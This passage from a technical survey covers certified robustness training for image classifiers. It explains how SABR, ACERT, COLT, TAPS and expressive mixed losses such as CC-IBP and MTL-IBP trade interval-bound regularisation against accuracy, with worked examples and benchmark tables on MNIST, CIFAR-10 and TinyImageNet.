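Six layers in the PGD network, four in the IBP network and only two in the SABR network multiply the radius by a factor between 10 and 100, although Müller and colleagues write that most layers do. Training on boxes lowers the factors mainly in the early layers, and the average factor in the IBP network's last layer is more than twice that in the PGD network's. Row sums overstate the growth in the IBP network because they include weights on neurons that are off across the whole region and so have a radius of zero. Nearly three-quarters of the IBP network's neurons are off in this way.

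For a network without ReLUs, a short formula gives the effect of the region ratio λ. Let R be the most that any allowed change can raise the score gap. The attack finds the worst corner of the region, and SABR then moves the centre of the box back towards the clean input, which leaves the gap at the centre (1 − λ)R above the clean gap. The true radius of the gap over the small box is λR, and IBP inflates it to λR divided by the propagation tightness, the share of the IBP radius that is real. Adding the parts gives

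bound = clean gap + R · [1 + λ · (1/tightness − 1)]

The SABR bound equals the true worst case at λ = 0 and the IBP bound at λ = 1. For fixed weights, its overestimate in a linear network is proportional to λ. In the small network without ReLUs, the clean gap is −2.5, R is 2 and the tightness is 0.5, so the bound is 2λ − 0.5. A looser network benefits more from a small box. At a tightness of 0.05, IBP on the full region overstates R by a factor of 20, while SABR with λ = 0.1 overstates it by a factor of 2.9.

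### ReLU layers

ReLUs break this proportion. If the input to a ReLU has centre c and radius δ, the radius of its output is

- 0 if c is at most −δ, because the neuron is off throughout the box
- (c + δ)/2 if c lies between −δ and δ, because the neuron is unstable
- δ if c is at least δ, because the neuron is on throughout the box

A ReLU therefore never widens an interval, but how much it narrows one depends on δ. In a very small box, hardly any neurons are unstable, so the average output radius is δ times the share of neurons that are active. In a very large box, nearly all neurons are unstable, and the average is close to δ/2. If the centres are spread symmetrically around zero, the average is exactly δ/2 at every box size. Shi and colleagues assumed this symmetry when they designed their initial weights.

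Trained networks have more neurons off than on, so their box centres tend to be negative. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius grows faster than linearly with δ if a centre at −z is more likely than one at +z for every positive z.

The proof looks at what happens when the box becomes slightly wider. A neuron that is on passes on the whole increase, an unstable neuron passes on half of it, and a neuron that is off passes on nothing. The average output radius therefore rises at the rate

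½ · P(unstable) + P(on)

where P is the share of neurons in each state. As δ grows, neurons with centres at −δ switch from off to unstable, which raises their contribution to the rate from 0 to ½. Neurons with centres at +δ switch from on to unstable, which lowers theirs from 1 to ½. Since there are more neurons at −δ than at +δ, the rate keeps rising.

The simplest case has centres spread evenly between −1 and 0. For δ up to 1, only neurons with centres above −δ have any output radius, and the average is

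∫ (c + δ)/2 dc, from c = −δ to c = 0, which equals δ²/4

A box of radius 0.4 has an average output radius of 0.04, and one of radius 0.2 has 0.01, so halving the input radius divides the average output radius by four. When δ exceeds 1, every neuron is unstable and the average output radius is δ/2 − ¼, so it grows linearly again.

This case is extreme because no neuron is active at the centre of its box. Suppose instead that 26% of the centres are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest between −1 and 0, which matches the share of active neurons in the IBP network. The average output radius is then 0.26δ + 0.12δ². Halving δ from 1 to 0.5 divides the output radius by 2.4, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 divides it by only slightly more than 2. The theorem applies in both cases, but the effect is weak for small boxes.

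If most neurons are on, the effect reverses. In the small two-neuron network, both neurons are on around the point (0.9, 0.1). A box of radius 0.1 centred there gives a gap radius of 0.4, four times the box radius. A box of radius 1 with the same centre gives a gap radius of 2.9, less than three times the box radius, because both neurons have become unstable.

### Growth through a whole network

The theorem covers a single ReLU layer. Under its assumption, the layer's growth factor starts at the fraction of neurons that are on and can rise to at most ½. With 26% of neurons on, the factor less than doubles, however large the box becomes. Any stronger effect has to build up over several layers. The theorem does not cover that case, because the boxes that reach later layers have unequal radii and centres shifted by earlier unstable neurons.

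The evidence for whole networks is experimental. Müller and colleagues computed the interval loss of networks they had already trained, using boxes of increasing size. The loss rose almost exponentially with box size in the SABR and IBP networks, but only slightly faster than linearly in the PGD network. They attribute the difference to the PGD network's many unstable neurons, especially in its later layers. Once a neuron is unstable, widening its input interval further widens its output interval by half as much, so the growth is linear.

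Some of the near-exponential growth may come from the loss formula. When the bound on the gap is well below zero, ln(1 + exp(bound)) is close to exp(bound), so a bound that rises linearly gives a loss that rises exponentially. Raising the bound from −4 to −3 multiplies the loss by 2.7, while raising it from 3 to 4 multiplies it by only 1.3. A plot of the average radius of the gap intervals would separate the growth of the intervals from the effect of the formula, but the published curves show the loss.

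The same experiment shows that each network had adapted to the box size used in its training. At those sizes, λ = 0.05 for SABR and 1 for IBP, the SABR network had a much lower interval loss than the IBP network and a much smaller gap between its interval loss and clean loss. When the box covered the full region, the SABR network had the higher loss. Replacing the interval bounds with tighter CROWN bounds reduced the SABR network's loss considerably but did not help the IBP network, whose interval bounds were already nearly as tight.

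### The best λ depends on the verifier

To see how λ affects accuracy, Müller and colleagues trained a series of networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and tested them on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They certified each network with IBP, CROWN and MN-BaB, and measured adversarial accuracy with a PGD attack of 50 steps and five restarts.

Natural and adversarial accuracy both rose as λ fell. The three verifiers gave nearly the same certified accuracy at λ = 1, but diverged as λ decreased:

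- **IBP:** certified accuracy fell quickly, although the networks had been trained with interval bounds.
- **CROWN:** certified accuracy fell more slowly, but it did not benefit from the networks' higher accuracy.
- **MN-BaB:** certified accuracy first rose, then fell once λ became too small.

The pattern held at both perturbation radii tested and was stronger in a narrower network, which has less spare capacity and is easier to over-regularise.

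Reducing λ makes the network robust on more images but makes that robustness harder to prove. IBP certifies fewer images overall, because training on small boxes does not directly lower the interval bound for the full region. MN-BaB can split unstable neurons, so its certified accuracy falls only when there are too many cases to check in the time allowed.

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in certified accuracy when they varied λ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Reducing λ at first raised both natural and certified accuracy. Below the best value, natural accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy dropped sharply. The best λ is therefore specific to a verifier and its time limit, and a faster verifier would probably favour a smaller box.

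### Tightness follows the size of the box

Tightness is fixed in the formula for linear networks, but training changes it. In their study of IBP training, Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with IBP, SABR and PGD at many values of ε between 0.00001 and 0.05. With IBP and SABR, tightness rose with ε to as much as 0.98, where interval bounds are almost exact. With PGD, it hardly changed.

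At radii ε up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), this extra tightness lowered both natural and certified accuracy. From 0.01 (about 2.6/255) upwards, it still lowered natural accuracy but raised certified accuracy, because the networks became so much easier to certify.

They then varied ε for three fixed values of λ and plotted tightness against λε, the radius of the box that SABR propagates. Tightness depended much more on λε than on ε. A network trained at 8/255 with λ = 0.25 should therefore be about as tight as one trained with ordinary IBP at 2/255, because both propagate boxes of radius 2/255. The result also held on MNIST for ε up to 0.2, although at equal box sizes the networks trained with a smaller ε were slightly tighter.

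Scaling the box by λ separates two settings that IBP ties together. The radius ε determines how far the attack can move the input, and so the size of the region over which the network is trained to be robust. The box radius λε determines how strongly training pushes the weights towards values that make interval bounds exact. In IBP the box radius is ε, so training for robustness over a larger region always increases the pressure for tight bounds.

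The effect shows up on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network from the earlier comparison of tightness and accuracy.

| Training | ε | Natural accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, SABR's network is less than a quarter as tight as IBP's and has higher natural and certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR's network is almost as tight as IBP's, and the two have nearly the same certified accuracy.

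Mao and colleagues also varied λ on the larger CNN7 at ε = 2/255. Natural and certified accuracy both improved as λ fell to 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5. CTBENCH used a much smaller λ of 0.1 at the same radius. Part of the difference may come from the verifier, which had 200 seconds per image in Mao and colleagues' experiment and 1,000 in CTBENCH. The CTBENCH network also shrank the outputs of unstable ReLUs, which weakens the regularisation further.

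### Why larger radii need larger boxes

In the CTBENCH comparison of certified training methods, networks with lower tightness had higher certified accuracy at the smaller radii, but not clearly at the larger ones. The best networks at the smaller radii had tightness close to 0, while tightness was much higher overall at the larger radii. The networks also differ in training method, so the comparison does not prove that low tightness caused the better results at small radii. The experiments that varied only λ give more direct evidence that it did.

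The adversarial accuracies in CTBENCH suggest why the relation weakens at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD network's adversarial accuracy was 16 points higher than the IBP network's, so weaker regularisation can leave much more robustness for a verifier to prove. At 8/255, adversarial accuracy was 35.93% for PGD and 35.48% for IBP. Training with PGD instead of IBP raised natural accuracy from 48.51% to 78.71%, but the network withstood attacks on almost no additional images, and the verifier could no longer prove robustness on the images where it withstood them. EDAC, a better adversarial method, reached 42.48% adversarial accuracy, so some room for improvement remains at this radius too.

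The values of λ chosen for SABR fit this explanation. The table shows the settings from Müller and colleagues' original experiments and from CTBENCH, which sometimes trained at a larger ε than it used for testing.

| Dataset and test ε | λ, original | Box radius, original | λ, CTBENCH | Training ε, CTBENCH | Box radius, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
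| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.2/255 | 0.1 | 3/255 | 0.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 | 0.7 | 8/255 | 5.6/255 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 | 0.4 | 1/255 | 0.4/255 |

Between the two CIFAR-10 settings, ε increases by a factor of 4, but the original box radius increases by a factor of 28. The ratio also varies with the dataset. TinyImageNet has the smallest ε in the table but uses a ratio of 0.4, four times the ratio for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

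The agreement between the two sets of ratios is weaker evidence than it looks, because CTBENCH mostly kept the published values. It raised λ in steps of 0.1 only when many images withstood attacks without being certified, and stopped when the results no longer improved consistently. This procedure could not have found a smaller ratio that worked better.

The larger training radius adds regularisation in a different way. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH trained with ε = 3/255 and λ = 0.1. If the attack moves a pixel as far as it can, the small interval for that pixel runs from 2.4/255 to 3/255 away from its clean value. This interval lies entirely outside the test region, so the network has to be robust to larger changes than those used in testing. CTBENCH also gave the clean loss a weight of 0.3, which weakens the regularisation.

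These settings interact, so the ratio alone does not determine the strength of regularisation. However, Kaulen and colleagues found in an automated search that the ratio was highly important for SABR in every setting they tested.

### A separate radius for each input

SABR uses the same λ for every training image, although some images are much harder to certify than others. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks each CIFAR-10 test image could be certified on at ε = 8/255. They found 2,268 images that could be certified on all six and 5,206 that could be certified on none. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 18 and 766. The difficulty therefore lies partly in the images, and training for robustness over the full region around the hardest ones may reduce accuracy without producing more certificates.

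In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) give each image its own radius. Their method, ACERT, keeps the box centred on the clean image and uses the largest radius at which IBP can still certify that image, up to a fixed cap.

1. Compute the largest score gap at the clean image. If it is zero or positive, set the radius to 0, so that the loss is the ordinary clean loss.
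2. Compute the IBP bound on the gaps at the cap. If every bound is negative, use the cap as the radius.
3. Otherwise, search for the radius at which the largest bound is exactly 0.
4. Update the weights to lower the interval loss for the box with that radius.

The search in step 3 has a single answer when the largest bound rises continuously and strictly with the radius. Nurlanov and colleagues observed this in networks with the usual initial weights. In the small two-neuron network, the bound for a box of radius δ around the clean input is 4δ − 2.5, which is 0 at δ = 0.625, so ACERT would train on a box of that radius instead of 1. The nearest misclassified input is 1.25 away, so IBP certifies half the true radius.

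Because the largest bound is 0 at the chosen radius, the loss for such an image lies between ln 2 and the logarithm of the number of classes. Its value is a poor measure of progress, but its gradient is still useful. A step that lowers the bound at the current radius increases the radius at which the bound reaches 0, so the image is certified over a larger box. Nurlanov and colleagues derive this from the implicit function theorem, which gives the gradient of the radius with respect to the weights as the negative gradient of the bound divided by the rate at which the bound rises with the radius.

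ACERT reduces over-regularisation differently from SABR. Its loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss inside its box, but the box may be much smaller than the perturbation region, and ACERT does not use an attack to find errors outside it. In the SABR experiments, small boxes of a fixed size around clean images gave poor certified accuracy. ACERT does not fix the box size, so the boxes can grow as the network becomes more robust.

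The main measure in *Adaptive Certified Training* is the average certified radius, given here as a percentage of the cap. The table below shows the CIFAR-10 results, for which the cap was 8.8/255. Its second column gives the weight on the clean loss. The IBP networks use Shi and colleagues' recipe.

| Training | Clean-loss weight | Natural accuracy (%) | Average certified radius (% of cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
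| IBP | 0 | 48.94 | 41.23 |
| IBP | 0.8 | 62.84 | 40.70 |
| SABR | 0 | 52.38 | 42.45 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21 | 41.80 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63 | 41.20 |

Without a clean loss, ACERT was 13 points more accurate than IBP. When IBP was given a large clean-loss weight, ACERT led by only 1.8 points in natural accuracy and 0.5 points in certified radius. The advantage was larger for networks with high natural accuracy. At 75% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the cap, against 9% for IBP. At 38% on TinyImageNet, the figures were 14% and 7%.

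Nurlanov and colleagues certified every network with IBP alone. This favours methods that keep the full-region intervals narrow, and it probably understates the certified radius of SABR networks, which gain the most from branch and bound. The average certified radius also differs from certified accuracy at a fixed ε, because a network can have a high average when many images are certified over small regions, even if few are certified at the radius of interest.

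Searching for the radius slows training, though less than one might expect. Two search steps were enough for good results, and with them a training step took about 3.3 times as long as an IBP step. Earlier adaptive methods for adversarial training chose the radius more roughly, for example by stopping the attack early or moving along a line in fixed steps.

Giving each image its own radius did not remove the need to increase ε gradually. When Nurlanov and colleagues trained without a schedule on CIFAR-10, ACERT's natural accuracy without a clean loss fell from 62.21% to 52.65%, and its average certified radius fell from 41.80% to 38.95%. They suggest that images with large certified radii over-regularise the network early in training. IBP without a clean loss fell further, to 33.44% natural accuracy and an average certified radius of 29.64%. ACERT therefore raises the cap on the radius gradually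 from 0 at the start of training, as IBP does with ε.

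## Interval bounds for the early layers and attacks for the later ones

SABR and ACERT shrink the box that enters the network, but the box still passes through every layer and gains excess width on the way. Another approach is to stop the interval calculation at a hidden layer and use an attack to search the resulting box for the point that produces the highest loss after the remaining layers.

### COLT and training in stages

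*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) combines bounds and attacks in this way in a method called COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). A verifier encloses everything the early layers can output in a convex region, and an adversary searches that region for points that the later layers misclassify. These points are called latent adversarial examples because they lie in a hidden layer, and there may be no input that produces them.

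*Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which adopts the same training scheme, describes the region by a centre a and a matrix A. It contains all points

a + Ae, with every entry of e between −1 and 1

A box is the special case where A is diagonal. Because a linear layer multiplies A by its weights, contributions that cancel in the network also cancel in the region. For unstable ReLUs, the region uses CAP's two parallel lines. On the small two-neuron network, the highest score gap in this region is +0.5, compared with +1.5 in the IBP box and a true maximum of −0.5.

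COLT begins with ordinary adversarial training of the whole network. It then freezes the first layer, computes the region of that layer's outputs for each example, and trains the other layers on points that PGD finds in that region. Each later stage freezes one more layer. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which introduced IBP-R, Balunovic and Vechev set a separate training radius and regularisation strength for every stage. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they reached 60.5% certified and 78.4% natural accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best concurrent method.

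COLT freezes layers because the attack provides no gradient for how a latent adversarial example depends on the region, and therefore on the weights of the early layers. Without that gradient, the early layers cannot learn to produce a tighter region in response to the attack. The later layers learn to tolerate the region's excess size, which only regularisation terms limit. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) describes a related weakness in which attacks on a loose region easily find strong latent adversarial examples far inside it, and training on those examples alone does not guarantee a tighter region.

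Stagewise training was also slow, taking almost two days for a four-layer network. Simple bound propagation could not certify the trained network, so Balunovic and Vechev used mixed-integer programming, which is exact but slow. The COLT code from ETH Zurich (2020) needs Gurobi, a separate optimisation program, and can take several days to certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### An attack inside the box

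*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), which trains all the layers together. TAPS divides the network into an early part and a late part, and does the following for each training example.

1. Propagate the full perturbation region through the early part with IBP. This gives a box at the split, with an interval from lⱼ to uⱼ for each neuron j.
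2. For each wrong class i, run a PGD attack inside the box, through the late part only, to find the point with the highest score gap gᵢ.
3. Insert the highest gap found for each class into ln(1 + Σ exp(gᵢ)).

IBP overestimates the range of outputs the early layers can produce, so the box is too large. The attack may miss the worst point in the box and therefore underestimate the worst-case loss there. The two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

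For example, suppose the small two-neuron network is the late part of a longer one, so its two inputs come from earlier layers. These inputs actually fill the square from −1 to 1, where the true worst gap is −0.5, but IBP gives each an interval from −1.2 to 1.2. Continuing IBP through the late part would give each neuron an upper limit of 2.4 and bound the gap by 4.8 − 2.5 = +2.3. The highest gap in the IBP box is only −0.1, which is 0.4 above the true worst gap. An attack that starts at (0.2, 0.1) and takes three steps of 0.25 stops at (0.95, 0.1), where the gap is −0.6. This is 0.5 below the highest gap in the box, but only 0.1 below the true worst gap. A fourth step would reach the edge of the box and overestimate the true worst gap by 0.4.

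The two errors need not be similar in size. As with SABR, the result is not a sound bound, so a verifier has to certify the network after training.

### One attack for each wrong class

Ordinary adversarial training looks for a single input with the highest cross-entropy loss. That input can be classified correctly even when others in the same region are not. Suppose there are two wrong classes and an attack can reach three points, with these pairs of score gaps:

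- (−0.1, −0.1), with a loss of 1.03
- (0.1, −3), with a loss of 0.77
- (−3, 0.1), with a loss of 0.77

The first point has the highest loss of the three, but it is the only one the network classifies correctly. Two separate attacks, one for each gap, both find +0.1, which reveals both errors and gives a loss of 1.17. If every attack were perfect and every gap it found were negative, the network would be robust on the whole box.

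Mao and colleagues compared training with a single attack and with separate attacks on MNIST at ε = 0.3. With one ReLU layer in the late part of the network, the single attack gave only 31.47% natural accuracy, while separate attacks gave 97.94% natural and 93.62% certified accuracy. With three or six ReLU layers, separate attacks improved certified accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The number of attack steps made little difference. With one restart, certified accuracy was 93.36% with one step, 93.62% with 20 steps and 93.46% with 100 steps.

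### The gradient connector

The later layers train on the attacked point ẑ as they would on an ordinary input. The early layers affect the loss only through the box's lower and upper bounds, so training them requires knowing how fast ẑ changes as those bounds change. The attack does not define this rate, so Mao and colleagues define it with a rule they call the gradient connector.

One simplification comes from the shape of the box. In a single PGD step, changing the interval of one neuron affects neither the sign of the gradient nor the projection for any other neuron. Mao and colleagues assume that this also holds, approximately, for several steps. Each coordinate of ẑ then depends only on its own lower end l and upper end u, and the connector sets

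∂ẑ/∂u = max(0, 1 − (u − ẑ) / (c(u − l)))

∂ẑ/∂l = max(0, 1 − (ẑ − l) / (c(u − l)))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the attack ends exactly at u, the upper end receives the full gradient. The share falls as ẑ moves away from that end and reaches zero at a distance of c times the width of the interval.

At c = 0, only a point exactly on an end of the box passes back a gradient. Attacks often stop inside the box, so many neurons would receive no gradient. A tiny shift of the box could also switch the gradient between 0 and 1, and similar jumps made some tight relaxations hard to train with.

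At c = 1, both ends receive some gradient wherever the point lies. For example, if the interval runs from 0 to 2 and the attack stops at 1.9, the upper end receives 0.95 of the gradient and the lower end 0.05. Training then lowers the upper end, as it should, but also pushes the lower end down a little, which widens the interval.

With c = 0.5, the upper end receives 0.9 and the lower end 0. A smaller c leaves a band in the middle of the interval where neither end receives a gradient (from 0.6 to 1.4 if c = 0.3), and a larger c creates a band where both do. At 0.5, every point except the middle passes its gradient to the nearer end only. If the two ends coincide, each receives half, so the early part trains as if ẑ were an ordinary output.

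Experiments supported this reasoning. Mao and colleagues measured the share of examples for which the late part classified every attacked point correctly, which they call TAPS accuracy. It was highest at c = 0.5, and both TAPS accuracy and natural accuracy were poor at c = 0.

### Starting from a small box

The attack can correct only the errors that IBP makes after the split. If the original two-neuron network is split after its hidden layer, the box at the split runs from 0 to 2 for both neurons. The later part computes h₁ + h₂ − 2.5, and the attack finds the corner (2, 2), where the gap is +1.5. This equals the IBP bound, because the box at the split has already lost the dependence between the two neurons. The attack ends at the upper end of both intervals, so the connector passes back the full gradient and TAPS trains this network just as IBP would.

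STAPS deals with this by starting TAPS from SABR's small box. It carries that box through the early part and attacks again at the split. On the two-neuron network with λ = 0.1, STAPS gives the same gap of −0.3 as SABR, because the late part is linear and IBP adds no error there.

In deeper networks, STAPS can differ from both SABR and TAPS. Interval errors accumulate with depth even in a small box, so Mao and colleagues argue that SABR has to regularise either the early layers too little or the late layers too much. TAPS reduces regularisation only in the late layers, while STAPS reduces it across the whole network.

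They checked part of this argument on networks trained in different ways by comparing the interval bound over the late layers with the attack's estimate. A large difference indicates that training has put little pressure on those layers to keep intervals narrow. The difference was smaller in SABR networks than in TAPS networks, and largest in STAPS networks.

### Measured approximation errors

Mao and colleagues also measured the error in each method's estimate. They used a three-layer network trained with TAPS, which was small enough for an exact solver to find the largest score gap in the perturbation region of every MNIST test image. They then subtracted this exact value from each estimate.

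IBP overestimated the gap on every image. SABR with λ = 0.4 underestimated it on some images, but its mean error was about a sixth of IBP's. TAPS had a mean error about a fifth of SABR's.

TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance, ahead of a PGD attack with 50 steps and three restarts. These measures matter because large errors can cancel between images and leave a mean near zero. The network had trained on the TAPS loss, which could favour TAPS because networks adapt to the estimate they train on, but Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained with other methods. These results are for very small networks on an easy dataset.

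### Multiplying by the interval loss

Low error in the loss does not make a network easy to certify. Mao and colleagues therefore train on a product:

L = L_TAPS · L_IBP

The product of the TAPS and IBP losses is near zero if either loss is, so an example should satisfy the combined loss if TAPS handles it or IBP certifies it. In practice, training averages each loss over a batch of 128 or 256 images before multiplying, which reduces gradient noise. This weakens the either-or reading, because an image with a TAPS loss of zero still receives a gradient from its IBP loss as long as other images in the batch have a nonzero TAPS loss.

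They also change the balance between the two factors in the gradient:

2/(1 + w) · [ w · L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP ]

With w = 1 this is the ordinary product rule. The default is w = 5, which favours the TAPS gradient. While ε is still growing, the network trains on the interval loss without TAPS.

The table shows the effect of w on MNIST at ε = 0.3. In the row marked ∞, the interval loss serves only to weight the TAPS gradient. An asterisk marks networks that were evaluated on only part of the test set because of a two-day limit.

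| Training | Natural accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Proof time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.60 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| w = 0 | 97.37 | 93.32 | 93.06 | 2.7 |
| w = 1 | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
| w = 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| w = 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| w = 15* | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| w = 20* | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
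| w = ∞* | 98.00 | 94.00 | 45.00 | 569.7 |
| TAPS loss alone* | 98.50 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

Certified accuracy peaks at w = 5, only 0.47 points above IBP, and then drops sharply. Adversarial accuracy barely changes, so the drop comes from proofs that the verifier could not finish. At 817 seconds per image, the verifier can process only about 200 images in two days, so the figures in the last rows are rough. Even so, the gap between certified and adversarial accuracy is 77 points with the TAPS loss alone. TAPS is the most precise loss in the comparison, but it must be combined with a deliberately loose one to produce a network that a verifier can handle.

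On TinyImageNet the best weight was w = 10, with 20.89% certified accuracy, against 20.82% at w = 5 and 19.72% for IBP.

### Where to split the network

The position of the split also controls the strength of regularisation. Mao and colleagues trained the seven-layer CNN7, which has six ReLU layers, with zero to six of them in the late part. Putting none there gives IBP training, while putting all six there means that IBP handles no ReLU in the TAPS loss, although the interval loss in the product still covers the whole network. The CIFAR-10 results below include certified accuracy from both MN-BaB and plain IBP.

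| ReLU layers in the late part | Natural, 2/255 (%) | MN-BaB, 2/255 (%) | IBP, 2/255 (%) | Natural, 8/255 (%) | MN-BaB, 8/255 (%) | IBP, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27 | 56.14 | 53.54 | 48.15 | 34.60 | 34.26 |
| 1 | 70.10 | 57.48 | 41.86 | 49.76 | 35.10 | 32.92 |
| 2 | 70.74 | 57.39 | 40.24 | 47.28 | 33.12 | 28.94 |
| 3 | 71.88 | 58.23 | 34.41 | 48.76 | 33.12 | 29.14 |
| 4 | 72.45 | 59.47 | 31.88 | 50.19 | 34.35 | 29.14 |
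| 5 | 75.09 | 61.56 | 24.36 | 50.20 | 33.72 | 28.83 |
| 6 | 75.40 | 61.11 | 24.90 | 51.03 | 34.44 | 29.97 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, natural accuracy keeps rising as more of the later layers are trained with attacks, while certified accuracy rises only until those layers include five ReLU layers. The certified gains require the strong verifier, because regularisation is weaker and the share of inputs that IBP certifies falls by more than half.

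At 8/255, certified accuracy is best with one ReLU layer in the late part, drops suddenly with two, and recovers only partly with more. Mao and colleagues suspect that the interval loss begins to dominate and that training becomes harder. To test whether training becomes harder, they measured each network's TAPS accuracy at splits other than its own. If training works well, each network should score best at the split it was trained with. This held on MNIST and at 2/255, but at 8/255 the network trained with one ReLU layer in the late part scored best at every split. The networks with larger late parts had therefore minimised their own loss less well than the one-layer network did.

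The advantage over IBP at 8/255 may not be real. Three repeated runs of the best setting averaged 34.57% (standard deviation 0.46 points), no better than the 34.60% of the single IBP run in the table.

A larger late part also takes longer to train, because each wrong class needs its own attack through it. On TinyImageNet, which has 199 wrong classes per image, enlarging the late part from one ReLU layer to two raised training time from 85 to 262 hours and certified accuracy from 20.82% to 20.84%.

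TAPS and STAPS had mixed results against SABR in the original comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS had 75.09% natural and 61.56% certified accuracy, below SABR's 79.24% and 62.84%, even though it estimated the loss more closely on small networks. STAPS reached 79.76% and 62.98%, but its certified accuracy averaged 62.72% over three runs, no better than SABR's. On TinyImageNet, STAPS had a clearer gain, with 22.16% certified accuracy against SABR's 20.46% and almost the same natural accuracy.

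## Weighted mixtures of the adversarial and interval losses

SABR combines an attack with interval bounds by placing a small box around the attacked input, and TAPS does so by attacking a box at a hidden layer. De Palma and colleagues proposed that the exact mechanism matters little as long as a single parameter can move the training loss all the way from the adversarial loss to the interval loss, letting researchers tune the strength of regularisation for each task. To test this, they built three losses that do little more than average the adversarial and interval losses.

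### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it has a parameter α between 0 and 1, the mixing weight, and meets four conditions:

- At α = 0, it equals the adversarial loss.
- At α = 1, it equals the interval loss over the full perturbation region.
- At every α in between, it lies between those two values.
- It changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.

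SABR meets all four conditions, with the region ratio λ as α, because its boxes are nested and grow continuously from the attacked point to the full region. The SABR variant that shrinks the outputs of unstable ReLUs does not qualify, because its loss at λ = 1 is no longer the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss. TAPS does not qualify either, because its split can only move by whole layers.

The definition does not require a loss to be close to the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss lies between the adversarial and interval losses, so for any one image and fixed weights, some α makes the mixture equal to it. That α varies from image to image and changes during training, but the mixture uses one α for the whole dataset.

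### Three ways of mixing

All three new losses use the same two computations. An attack returns an input at which the score gap for wrong class i is gᵢ and the loss is L_adv. IBP over the full perturbation region gives the upper bounds ūᵢ and the loss L_IBP.

CC-IBP (for "convex combination", a weighted average) mixes the score gaps and then computes the cross-entropy:

ln(1 + Σ exp((1 − α)gᵢ + αūᵢ))

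MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") mixes the losses:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which puts the weights in the exponents:

L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

These mixtures are expressive. The attacked input lies in the perturbation region, so gᵢ never exceeds ūᵢ. Their weighted average therefore rises from gᵢ to ūᵢ as α increases. Cross-entropy increases with every gap, so the loss rises too. The same reasoning applies to the averages of the losses and of their logarithms.

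In the small two-neuron network, the successful attack finds a gap of −0.5 and IBP gives a bound of +1.5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP uses a gap of 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1.5 = −0.3. The table compares the losses after this attack and after the one that got stuck at a gap of −2.5, with λ = 0.1 for SABR.

| Loss | After the successful attack | After the failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.474 | 0.079 |
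| Exp-IBP | 0.539 | 0.107 |
| CC-IBP | 0.554 | 0.116 |
| SABR | 0.554 | 0.079 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.597 | 0.241 |
| IBP | 1.701 | 1.701 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.474. CC-IBP and SABR give the same loss after the successful attack, and in a network without ReLUs they do so whenever α = λ and the attack is perfect. With ReLUs they differ, because the width of a propagated box is no longer proportional to λ.

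In the failed-attack example, SABR's small box lies where both neurons are off, so no gradient reaches the first-layer weights. The mixtures always include bounds for the full region, so some gradient reaches those weights however poor the attack is. They all still underestimate the worst-case loss here.

### The order of the three losses

For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss. Consider the cross-entropy as a curve along the straight line from the adversarial gaps gᵢ to the interval bounds ūᵢ. The CC-IBP loss is the height of this curve at α, and the MTL-IBP loss is the height at α of the chord joining its ends. The slope of the curve is the average of the differences ūᵢ − gᵢ, weighted by the predicted class probabilities, with a difference of 0 for the right class. The slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of these differences, which cannot be negative,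 so the curve never rises above the chord.

MTL-IBP is never lower than Exp-IBP either, by the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means. The logarithm bends downward, so

ln[(1 − α)L_adv + αL_IBP] ≥ (1 − α) ln L_adv + α ln L_IBP

and taking exponentials of both sides gives the result.

Either CC-IBP or Exp-IBP can be the larger loss. With one wrong class, Exp-IBP never exceeds CC-IBP, because the logarithm of ln(1 + exp(g)) is concave in g. With two wrong classes, Exp-IBP can be larger. For example, with adversarial gaps of 0 and 3, interval bounds of 3 and 3, and α = 0.5, CC-IBP is 3.24 and Exp-IBP is 3.39.

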